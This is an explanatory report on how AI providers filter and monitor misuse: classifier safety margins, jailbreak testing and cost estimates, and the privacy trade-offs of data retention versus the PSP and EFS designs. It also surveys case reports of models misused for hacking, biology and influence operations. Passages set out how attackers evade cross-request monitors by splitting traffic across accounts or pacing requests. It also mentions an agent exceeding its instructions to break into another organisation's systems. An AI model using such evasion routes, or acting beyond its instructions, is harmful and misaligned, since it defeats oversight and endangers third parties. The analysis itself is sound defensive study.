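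In a later post, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four groups. Fable 5's classifiers should block requests that mainly help attackers, such as writing ransomware. They should also block high-risk work that professionals do legitimately, such as breaking into a client's network to test its security. Lower-risk work, such as scanning public systems, falls partly inside the safety margin, so the classifiers allow some of it but block a lot. They should allow ordinary debugging and patching, though they block some of these requests by mistake.

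The biology filter had the widest margin at launch, and the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of questions it affected sometimes comically broad. Anthropic feared that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and a more precise classifier would have taken weeks or months longer.

In August Anthropic rewrote the biology constitution with advice from experts and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. People could now ask Fable 5 about their lab results or symptoms with far fewer interruptions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so professional biologists gained much less than patients and students.

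The filters' safety margin has remained fairly wide. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, reports that the filters raise fewer false alarms than they did at Fable 5's launch, but block requests more often than those on Opus 5, a less capable model.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a whole field, effectively giving the user a model without safeguards in that field. Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because an amateur trying to make a weapon would need help with many steps and couldn't tell whether the answers were correct, so a single answer would not help much.

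Researchers define "universal jailbreak" differently. In Anthropic's 2025 prize programme, a universal jailbreak had to get the model to answer all ten questions, while other testers accept a method that works on three-quarters of requests. "No universal jailbreak found" can therefore mean different things in different reports.

Jailbreaks can also make a model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 with difficult science questions, and the model's score fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. The gap between the two jailbreaks worried them because it suggests that attackers could find methods that do less damage to the model's abilities.

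Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible at present. The company therefore combines several imperfect protections, an approach it calls "defense in depth". It tries to ensure that any jailbreak is either narrow or very difficult to find. It also monitors usage so that it can shut down jailbreaks that succeed, and stores customers' data for 30 days for this purpose. If an attacker needs a week to find a method and Anthropic disables it within a day of its first use, the attacker has gained little.

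The tests before Fable 5's launch give some support to the first half of this plan:

- Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, got a guarded model to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. Adapting its method to the launch version of the safeguards took five days.
- Anthropic's automated attacker completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards.
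- The UK's AI Security Institute needed only a few hours to get answers to single questions about hacking. After about two more days it could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a long one.

The bug bounty is weaker evidence than its 1,000 hours suggest. Nearly all of the attempts, about 100,000, were against Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, and they produced two narrow jailbreaks. Only 2,000 submissions targeted Fable 5 itself, and none succeeded. Participants also had no API access, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks.

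The plan depends on narrow jailbreaks being relatively harmless. This is more plausible for biological weapons, which take many difficult steps, than for hacking, where one working exploit may be enough. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks partly accounts for this difference. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to the attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Reviewers can then raise the rating if a single result is dangerous enough.

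Anthropic judged every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June to be minor by its own standards, including the one that prompted the government order taking the model offline that month.

### Comparing providers

Most of these figures come from a company testing its own product. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, published a comparison of four providers' models under identical conditions. FAR.AI had previously helped Anthropic by attacking versions of its classifiers, but it ran the same automated attacks on every model.

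*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures how much an attacker using FAR.AI's software would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The tests covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats and used several hundred thousand prompts.

| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
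|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | More than $14,000 (none found) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | More than $14,000 (none found) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 |

The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), explains that the cost figure is a statistical lower bound where the tests found no universal jailbreak. The true cost for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could be much higher. But $14,000 would not deter a serious criminal group, let alone a government, and FAR.AI says the result doesn't certify either model as secure.

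The estimates also assume a low-effort attacker who tries combinations at random. With expert guidance, FAR.AI found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models. It also withheld some attacks. All four results are for models as they were in July.

FAR.AI attributes the gap to investment, since other companies already use defences against every weakness it found. Protection can vary just as much within a single model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker describes a model that testers jailbroke in about five hours on a narrow set of biological requests but in only about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. The model's developer had put its effort into the biology safeguards.

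If Fable 5 blocks a request, the user can try Grok 4.5 next. For anything both models can do, the public's protection therefore depends largely on the model whose safeguards are easier to bypass.

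## Monitoring across requests and the conflict with customer privacy

A filter that checks each request separately can miss misuse spread across many requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* describes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. A person asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in another about remote access or about what security tools can detect. A network administrator could have good reasons for asking either question, but the two questions may be preparation for an attack if they come from the same account.

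Some jailbreaks also become obvious only when many requests are viewed together. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* mentions best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one gets through. Each failed attempt on its own looks like an odd request that the filter handled correctly.

Providers use cross-request monitoring to look for patterns across many requests, sessions or accounts, which requires keeping some record of earlier requests. In 2026, this need came into conflict with the contracts of many companies in regulated industries, under which providers kept almost no such records.

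### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose, as an invented example, that one account in a million is malicious, and that a malicious user would be 1.5 times as likely as an honest one to send each request we see from an account. Before the first request, the odds that the account is malicious are about 1 to 1,000,000. Each request multiplies the odds by 1.5, so after *n* requests they are 1.5ⁿ to 1,000,000.

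| Requests seen from one account | Odds that the account is malicious |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 670,000 |
| 10 | 1 to 17,000 |
| 20 | 1 to 300 |
| 30 | 1 to 5 |
| 35 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 46 | 126 to 1 |

The odds of misuse pass even at the 35th request, although no single request would have justified a second look. Those odds are still too low to justify closing accounts, because about four in ten accounts with that record would be innocent. Eleven more requests would bring the odds above 100 to 1.

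A provider that discards each request after answering it cannot accumulate evidence across requests. It starts from the same one-in-a-million estimate each time, so the thousandth request looks no more suspicious than the first.

An attacker can get much the same result by using several accounts. Spread over ten accounts, the 35 requests come to three or four each, so the odds for each account are no more than about five in a million. The provider can combine the evidence only if it can link the accounts, perhaps through a shared payment card. An attacker can also work slowly. Someone who sends one such request a day never has more than 30 of them in a 30-day record, so the odds never rise above about 1 to 5. But an attack at that pace takes a long time, which helps the defenders somewhat.

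The arithmetic assumes that, once we know whether the user is malicious, one request doesn't help predict the next. Real requests are rarely this independent. A student writing a dissertation on ransomware may send 35 questions about it because of a single choice of topic. If every five requests carry only as much information as one, it takes about 175 to pass even odds that the user is malicious. Dependence can also strengthen the evidence. Houze's two questions are more suspicious together than their separate scores would imply, because each suggests a purpose for the other.

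A provider could delete the text and keep only a score for each request. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for customers whose prompts and answers it doesn't store, so some evidence can accumulate. But a score covers only what the classifier was built to detect. Once the text is deleted, nobody can run a better classifier on it, compare two conversations, or check whether the score was right.

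Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. The argument is therefore over what to retain, where to keep it and who may look at it.

### Zero data retention and its exceptions

Under a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, the provider does not store a customer's requests or the model's answers after processing them. According to its developer documentation, OpenAI by default keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and customers need its approval to have their content left out of these logs.

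Most regulated buyers came to want zero data retention (ZDR), according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. A bank that sends customer records to a model has fewer questions to answer if the provider keeps no copy. The provider also can't later leak the records or hand them to a court.

Zero data retention (ZDR) agreements have always had exceptions. Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that the company may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years, even under a ZDR agreement. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report them. Many features, such as file uploads and large overnight batches of requests, fall outside the agreements because they need to store data. ZDR also doesn't cover ordinary ChatGPT and Claude subscribers.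 People using the consumer apps, who far outnumber the business customers the 2026 dispute was about, had less protection throughout.

Providers had already tried to learn from conversations without having staff read them. In December 2024 Anthropic researchers described Clio, a system in which a Claude model summarised conversations, left out private details and grouped similar summaries together. Analysts saw descriptions of the groups, such as requests for help with a certain kind of programming. Clio also helped Anthropic find accounts that were coordinating to produce spam. Chatterji and colleagues later classified users' messages automatically for their study of ChatGPT, so that researchers did not have to read them.

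Clio protected privacy by reporting on large groups, which suits research on how people use a model. But a safety team looking for one attacker needs an alert about a particular account. Clio also needed stored conversations to analyse, so it couldn't work for a provider that had agreed not to keep any. Like Clio, the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic introduced in 2026 used software to read conversations, with little human review, but they monitored individual customers and changed where the conversations were stored.

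### The 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, the day it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began requiring that prompts and answers for these models be kept for 30 days on every platform that offered them. The rule affected only organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), since Anthropic already stored everyone else's data. Older Claude models stayed under their existing terms. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models that the rule now covers, most recently Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

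Anthropic also limited access to the stored data, which its staff can't read by default. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log that they can't alter records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless the system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic acknowledged that the rule could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. That makes it unlikely that the rule was a commercial ploy, but it doesn't show that 30 days is the right period. Help Net Security noted that Anthropic had argued for keeping data "for a meaningful period of time" without explaining why that meant 30 days.

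### Why customers objected

According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, most companies Anthropic consulted accepted the security argument, but many still found the models difficult to use. If Anthropic stored their data, they had to add it to their list of trusted data vendors, notify their own customers and update contracts. Some also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, drug-safety reports or information that could move a share price, and Anthropic's reviewers lack the clearance that the companies' own reviewers have.

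Customers of Bedrock, Amazon's cloud platform, also complained because AWS, Amazon's cloud division, required them at the launch to choose a setting under which it would keep their data and share it with the companies that make the models. The security firm Securosis objected that AWS had introduced this without warning and that a single command switched it on for a whole account. It also asked whether Anthropic could resist pressure from the US government to hand over data. Promises about internal access can't fully answer that worry, because a government can demand any data the company can read.

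Three days after the launch, Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw both models to comply with the government order. InfoQ (2026) advised teams that had already turned on data sharing to restore the old setting. AWS has since changed its terms and, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, now stores and processes the retained data itself without sharing it with the model's developer. This addresses the complaint about Anthropic seeing the data, but the objection to anyone keeping it remains.

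### OpenAI's and Anthropic's alternatives

On 19 August OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), which it was already testing with a few customers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes how it works. Prompts and answers go either into storage the customer controls or into OpenAI's storage, encrypted with keys the customer controls. Automated systems then examine related interactions together. If they find a risk, the customer receives a full alert, while OpenAI learns only the risk's category and severity. OpenAI can use this information to decide whether to act against the account. To appeal, the customer can choose to show OpenAI the relevant conversations.

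The next day Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote that the company was working with more than 100 customers on a similar system, The Stack reported. Anthropic announced the system on 1 September as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). The customer keeps the data in its own cloud account, and automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen the customer's credentials. Flags go directly to the customer, and no Anthropic employee needs to review them.

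EFS entered public beta in late November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the alert sent to customers, called a Safety Case. The alert contains no prompts or answers, so a customer's security team can load it into its usual alert software without spreading confidential text. The team can then look up the conversations in the customer's own storage.

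| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | OpenAI's PSP | Anthropic's EFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content is stored | With Anthropic, or with the cloud company on Bedrock and Google Cloud | In the customer's storage, or encrypted in OpenAI's | In the customer's own cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic or the cloud company, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer |
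| What the provider's staff learn | Approved reviewers can read flagged conversations | The category and severity of an alert | No conversation content |
| Who reviews a flag | Anthropic | The customer investigates; OpenAI decides whether to act on the signal | The customer |
| Who can suspend access | Anthropic | OpenAI | The customer can cut off its own users; Anthropic can still enforce its usage policy |

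The two designs are more alike than the companies' positions were in early August. Both let software read everything without giving the provider's staff access. They differ mainly in what happens after an alert. According to OpenAI's announcement, OpenAI receives a signal and decides how to respond. Anthropic's announcement leaves the next step to the customer and doesn't specify whether Anthropic also gets a copy of the flag.

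### The terms in December

OpenAI promised a rollout and a technical white paper for September. The white paper now exists, and OpenAI's developer documentation refers customers to one of its appendices. The same documentation sets out three arrangements for the company's more sensitive customers:

- **ZDR with PSP.** The customer sets up its own storage and meets some additional technical requirements.
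- **Private Retention with PSP.** OpenAI keeps encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and people do not review them unless the law requires it.
- **Safety Retention.** OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. It can impose this on specific customers if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, after notifying them in writing.

These terms are weaker than the August announcement in one respect. OpenAI said then that its staff would have no copy of the customer's keys and so could not read data in its storage. But the documentation for Private Retention allows human review when the law requires it, which suggests that someone could gain access in some circumstances.

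Private Retention may also keep only part of the record. OpenAI says it keeps flagged content and a sample of requests for at least one of its interfaces. Sampling helps protect privacy, but evidence accumulates more slowly. If a provider kept a random tenth of the requests in the invented example, the attacker could send about 350 before the odds rose above even, instead of 35.

Anthropic's 30-day rule remains the default for its strongest models. The headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change, because EFS is an option for eligible organisations and still requires somebody to store the data. Some customers waiting for EFS can use the Fable models with ZDR for their own internal applications, but Anthropic can withdraw this temporary permission, including in response to misuse.

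The temporary permission on Bedrock lasts until 31 December 2026. After that, AWS will keep all traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks, using storage and keys that customers control as part of the EFS programme. On Bedrock and Google's managed version of Claude, the cloud provider runs the safeguards instead of Anthropic and keeps the data in its own environment. The beta did not yet include Microsoft's platform when it opened.

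Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay for the storage and lose some features, such as batch jobs and agents hosted by Anthropic. They can still run agents on their own systems, but they then have more to build and maintain.

### When the customer is the wrongdoer

EFS should work best when the customer is the victim. Suppose a thief uses a bank's stolen API key, or a bank employee uses Claude to prepare a fraud. The bank has a strong incentive to stop it and can check which employee was logged in, what their job is and whether anyone authorised the work. Anthropic would see only the bank's account. The bank may well judge the alert faster and more accurately than a reviewer at Anthropic would.

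Leaving alerts and records with the customer works badly when the customer is behind the misuse. The people carrying out the attack then receive the alert and learn that they should change their methods. They also control the storage that holds the evidence. A provider could refuse to serve a customer whose records go missing, but it would find it harder to notice a customer who closed an alert and continued the misuse.

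OpenAI is better placed in this case because it receives a signal and can suspend the account. But it can't read the conversations to find out whether the signal is correct, and most signals are wrong when misuse is rare. It has to choose between cutting off a customer that may be innocent and waiting for an explanation from one that may be lying. An honest customer can clear itself by sharing the conversations, so a refusal would look suspicious. It would not prove much, though, because an innocent customer such as a law firm may have a legal duty to refuse.

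Safety Retention lets OpenAI investigate further, but OpenAI has to notify the customer in advance, and the human review covers content flagged under the new terms. A criminal who receives the notice can stop using the account before anyone reviews any content. The arrangement is more useful against a careless customer that wants to keep its access.

Both companies rely heavily on approving customers beforehand. A well-known hospital is much less likely than an anonymous account to be running a hacking operation, so the starting odds in the calculation may be far below one in a million. Approval is less reassuring when the customer is a software company with thousands of users. Anthropic is working to extend EFS to such products, where the company that receives an alert may know little about the user who triggered it.

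An attacker can also spread misuse across several customers' accounts. Suppose an attacker has stolen keys from ten companies and sends ten requests through each. The odds of misuse for each account are 1 to 17,000, far too low for an alert, though the hundred requests together would leave almost no doubt. Neither provider's announcement explains whether its software can combine records that different customers hold under different keys. Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic could combine the data on its own servers. Storing each customer's records separately may protect a bank's secrets from the provider, but it may also make it easier for an attacker to avoid detection by using several banks' accounts.

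A customer may also do nothing about an alert. As Help Net Security observes, a regulated firm that adopts EFS has to staff the alert queue itself. Large banks already have teams for this, but a smaller company might add the alerts to a list that nobody reads, especially if most are false alarms. Anthropic's announcement sets no deadline for a response. Gogia's view of PSP, that zero retention moves the work of investigating to the customer rather than removing it, also applies here.

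The customer may also have less reason to act when an outsider bears the harm. Pogorelec notes that EFS can flag an agent that goes beyond its instructions and breaks into another organisation's systems. The alert does not reach the victim, so the customer running the agent would learn of the break-in first and might prefer to keep it quiet. Laws on reporting security breaches may require the customer to report it in some cases.

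### What outsiders can verify

A customer can check parts of either design. It can inspect its own storage, see when the provider's software used its keys, and withdraw those keys. But it can't tell from this what the software did with the text after decrypting it, or whether a copy went somewhere else.

Hardware can help close this gap. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds privacy-preserving infrastructure, discusses two methods. Confidential computing runs a program in a protected area of a processor, so even the machine's operator can't easily read the data inside. Remote attestation lets the processor send a signed statement of exactly which program is running there. If an independent expert has inspected that program and found that it releases only a category and a severity, the customer no longer has to rely on the provider's word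 alone.

Tetali lists software updates and appeals among the unsolved problems. Providers have to update misuse detectors often because attackers adapt, and each update changes the program that the expert inspected. Someone then has to inspect it again, or customers have to trust a version that nobody has inspected. Publishing the program would make verification easier but would also show attackers what to avoid.

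Attestation also addresses only the privacy concern. It can show that a particular detector ran on the data, but not that the detector works well. The announcements of PSP and EFS contain no figures for how much misuse either system catches or how many of its alerts are false, so the public largely has to trust that the systems improve safety. An auditor could learn more by opening a business account, harmlessly simulating an attack over several weeks, and recording whether an alert arrived and what the provider did when nobody answered it.

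## What providers have found people misusing models for

When OpenAI opened its API in 2020, it mainly feared that people would use GPT-3 for influence operations, which are covert attempts to sway public opinion. It built its rules and detection tools around that danger and a few others it had anticipated, such as malware. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones OpenAI had feared most. The company had stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3 for purposes that included sending spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

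As an early safeguard, OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's answers. It expected propagandists to want long articles, because people had written such articles by hand in earlier campaigns. A pilot study then found that the limit had little effect on how often users broke the rules, and OpenAI came to think that short posts promoting misleading material might be the bigger problem.

OpenAI said in 2022 that it was looking for ways to publish statistics on safety incidents. Since then, providers have mostly published case studies, though Anthropic has produced one fairly large count.

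### A study of 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It excludes other banned accounts for which there was not enough detail. The researchers summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques that hackers use, which gave them 13,873 observations.

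Most users wanted help preparing for an attack. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3%) used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, moving from one computer to others in a network after breaking in. During the year, users shifted somewhat towards the later stages of an attack. Finding out which user accounts exist on a compromised system became 8.9% more common, while phishing became 8.6% less common.

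The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding ratings for the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and the actual or possible impact. Security teams traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any one makes the whole score zero. By that method, someone who had built working malware but had no known victim would score zero, even though a provider would want to catch them. Adding the ratings avoids this problem, but the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

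Among the accounts in the study, the share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. This share could have risen without any increase in the number of dangerous users. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the change. They also cite the growth in activity inside compromised networks as a sign that behaviour really changed. That growth offers some support, but investigators who had become better at recognising such activity would also have found more of it.

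Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) gives firmer evidence that investigators can no longer judge hackers' skill by how many techniques they use. The least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20. Five years ago, 16 techniques might have suggested a well-funded and experienced team.

### Two espionage campaigns

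A state-sponsored group that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 received the maximum risk score of 100. The group manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into trying to break into organisations around the world. Claude ran commands, exploited security flaws, stole credentials and made tactical decisions. Anthropic reports that Claude needed human input at only a few key moments. The group compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

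One attacker used 30 techniques, about the same number as each of dozens of medium-risk accounts in the study. Guru and colleagues attribute the danger this attacker posed to the software it built around Claude, which let the model carry out one stage of an attack after another without waiting for instructions.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that criminals and lone individuals were working in the same way by September 2026. It describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas, ranging from weapons development to a network of fake dating apps. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* calls a Russian-linked espionage campaign the most extensive of these cases.

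Anthropic labels the group behind the operation GTG-20006. The company says the evidence is consistent with public reporting linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, which the US and British governments have tied to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and defence companies. It stole software for a drone's vision system and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

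People chose the targets, reviewed the stolen data and adjusted the instructions that guided Claude's work. Once the phishing campaigns were running, adjusting those instructions was their main task in them. Claude researched targets, set up the phishing operation, carried out parts of the break-ins and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. If security software detected the group's malware, AI agents modified it until it went undetected.

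These automatic repairs could make defence more expensive. Attackers normally have to spend time and money replacing tools that have been detected, and security companies rely on that delay. Anthropic argues that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders, because capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", adapt faster than defenders can respond.

Microsoft had already described one of the group's methods in July 2026, so part of the account doesn't depend on Anthropic alone. But the description of how the people and the model divided the work comes from Anthropic's records of their conversations, which outsiders can't check.

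Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models during the nine-month period, and says safeguards greatly reduce the models' ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since Fable was public for less than three of those months and offline for part of that time.

### Biology research with more than one use

The September report also describes five biology cases. Anthropic believes no private company had previously published evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. They or their suppliers got around Anthropic's ban on access from certain countries, and some also disguised the purpose of the research.

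| Research | What Claude did | What the biology filter did |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity | Later edited accounts of the research | Blocked the original request for help with a grant application |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Helped with planning, data analysis and writing over several weeks | Confined the work to two of Anthropic's weakest models |
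| How the virus family that includes smallpox evades immune defences | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
| Cataloguing and optimising venom toxins, with the stated aim of finding new medicines | Helped build the catalogue and a system for designing new molecules | Largely let it proceed |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Helped with several projects and co-wrote progress reports that kept the toxins' identities vague | Largely let it proceed |

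The first two cases show that the filter can limit the help people get from Anthropic's models. The bird flu researcher couldn't use the stronger models for the work and got mostly clerical help from the weaker ones. The chikungunya researchers used a platform that served dozens of life scientists, and its developer had set it up to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. After Anthropic banned the associated accounts, the operator regained access within days.

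The grant application in the third case shows why a better filter wouldn't solve the problem. The applicant proposed to find genes that a virus uses to disable an immune defence, then confirm that removing one of them made the virus less harmful to mice. Anthropic judged that knowing these genes would be equally useful for weakening a virus and for making it more dangerous. Someone developing a vaccine and someone developing a weapon could therefore send the same request.

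Anthropic had designed the filter to stop novices from making known weapons, so it worked as intended when it let the toxin research through. A filter strict enough to block that research would also have blocked work on new painkillers. Anthropic concludes that filters can't identify intent in highly technical research like this, and that the only safe way to provide the most advanced biological capabilities is to restrict them to vetted users.

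The argument against relying on filters alone is convincing, but vetting has a similar weakness. Anthropic itself mentions Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research. A provider could have interviewed one of them, received honest answers and approved the application.

Vetting therefore has to cover a scientist's employer and funders too, and Anthropic proposes checking institutions. But these checks would also exclude many people doing harmless work. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

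Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it already sold vetted access and restricted use by country. It banned the users in the two toxin cases for evading its regional restrictions, which isn't the same as finding that they were developing weapons.

### Reports from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's threat reports now regularly describe the kind of influence operations the company feared in 2020. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which OpenAI published on 8 October 2026, describes one run from Russia and another from Iran. The Iranian group invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles about the conflict between the US and Iran with around a dozen publications, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). It used ChatGPT to improve the articles, write pitches to editors and generate batches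 of social media comments. The comments attracted few likes or replies.

The Russian group ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that this was the first Category 5 operation OpenAI had disrupted. OpenAI assigns these categories using the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far an influence operation has spread.

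The rating applies to the whole operation, and ChatGPT may have contributed little to its success. The group mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. Local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, produced much of the centre's published research themselves. However, the group also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of its false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials. Overall, OpenAI judged that both operations closely resembled earlier ones carried out without AI, although AI made some of the work easier.

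In June 2026 OpenAI also described a Chinese campaign against American data centres, and found no evidence that it had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity. Two months later, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described accounts promoting another supposed group of experts, this time based in Israel.

Google's latest report, from 16 November, focuses on hacking. Google believes that Russian-speaking hackers have carried out the first fully automated AI cyberattack (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The AI tools were fast but left obvious traces, so an attacker who leaves all the work to AI may be easier to investigate afterwards. Anthropic's 2025 case was almost fully automated, but people still made a few of the decisions.

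In September, Google described a criminal who used several AI agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in less than six hours. CyberInsider reports that Google drew on investigations by Mandiant, its incident-response business, and on its own tracking of attackers and activity detected on its platforms. These sources cover more than the records of Google's Gemini models would. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also covers misuse of other companies' tools.

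Most of Anthropic's and OpenAI's evidence of misuse comes from their own services, where they can read the instructions an attacker gives a model but may never learn whether the attack worked. Both also use public information and exchange findings with other companies. Investigators at a victim's office can establish what the attacker took, though they may not know which model the attacker used or what it was told to do.

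Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, thinks we can now assume that every attacker gets at least some help from AI, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. If he is right, how much a model helped a particular criminal matters much more than whether the criminal used one.

### Measuring how much a model helped

Anthropic uses "uplift" to mean how much more harm someone causes with AI than they would have caused without it. To assess uplift, the company looks at the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Uplift is hard to measure because a provider can observe only what happened with the model and has to estimate what would have happened without it.

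How much a model helps an attacker also depends on what the attacker would have used instead. Suppose a gang needs ten days to steal a customer database by hand, three days with a free downloaded model and two days with Claude. AI has saved the gang eight days, but blocking Claude would slow it by only one. The eight days matter to a government preparing for faster attacks, while the one day better indicates how much Anthropic's safeguards can achieve. Neither figure can be calculated from Anthropic's records, which would show only that the theft took two days.

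Attackers may use different models at different stages of their work, often together with ordinary websites and social media accounts, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026). OpenAI's 2025 report of the same name likewise found people adding AI to existing ways of working, including a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that wanted to work more efficiently and with fewer errors.

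Some of Anthropic's cases offer clues about how much AI helps attackers. One suspected affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters stole more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. That is fast, but there is no comparable case of the same people working without AI. Anthropic relies on its own judgement that campaigns like those in its report would have required many skilled operators a year earlier.

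A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code in place of human software engineers to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why the test had failed. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

For the bird flu research, Anthropic estimated that the uplift was limited, partly because the models involved can't perform biology research at an expert's level. This is a reasonable inference from the models' general abilities. Measuring the uplift directly would require comparing the project with a similar one that didn't use Claude, or comparing the laboratory's progress before and after it began using Claude.

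Showing how much harm a provider has prevented is equally hard. In May 2026 Google reported finding an attacker with a previously unknown exploit that Google believed was developed with help from AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google said its discovery "may have prevented that from happening". Nobody knows whether the attack would have worked if Google had missed it.

### What providers can see

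Providers have had this kind of evidence for only a few years. OpenAI could not see what people did with downloaded copies of GPT-2, and anyone who publishes a model's weights today has the same problem. Governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators have traditionally uncovered weapons programmes from recovered hardware and public sources, often without seeing the work in progress. Because the group in Yemen used a hosted model, Anthropic had a record of the group's engineers trying to understand a failed test on the day it happened.

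Providers' reports are still a poor guide to how common misuse is. Anthropic says that its published cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. The cases it detects are also unrepresentative, because careless people are easier to catch. Anthropic notes in its discussion of biology that users who openly state a harmful purpose are often unsophisticated, while more capable ones can hide theirs. The number of published cases could grow because misuse is increasing or because the company has hired more investigators.

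Companies also judge their own performance, and they have reason to present themselves as vigilant. A dramatic case can make both the threat and the investigation look impressive. In the weapons section of its September report, Anthropic uses "disrupted" to mean that it banned every account it could link to the people involved. Those bans may stop people from using Claude without stopping their project. The Yemeni group, for instance, had already built offline simulation tools that didn't depend on Claude.

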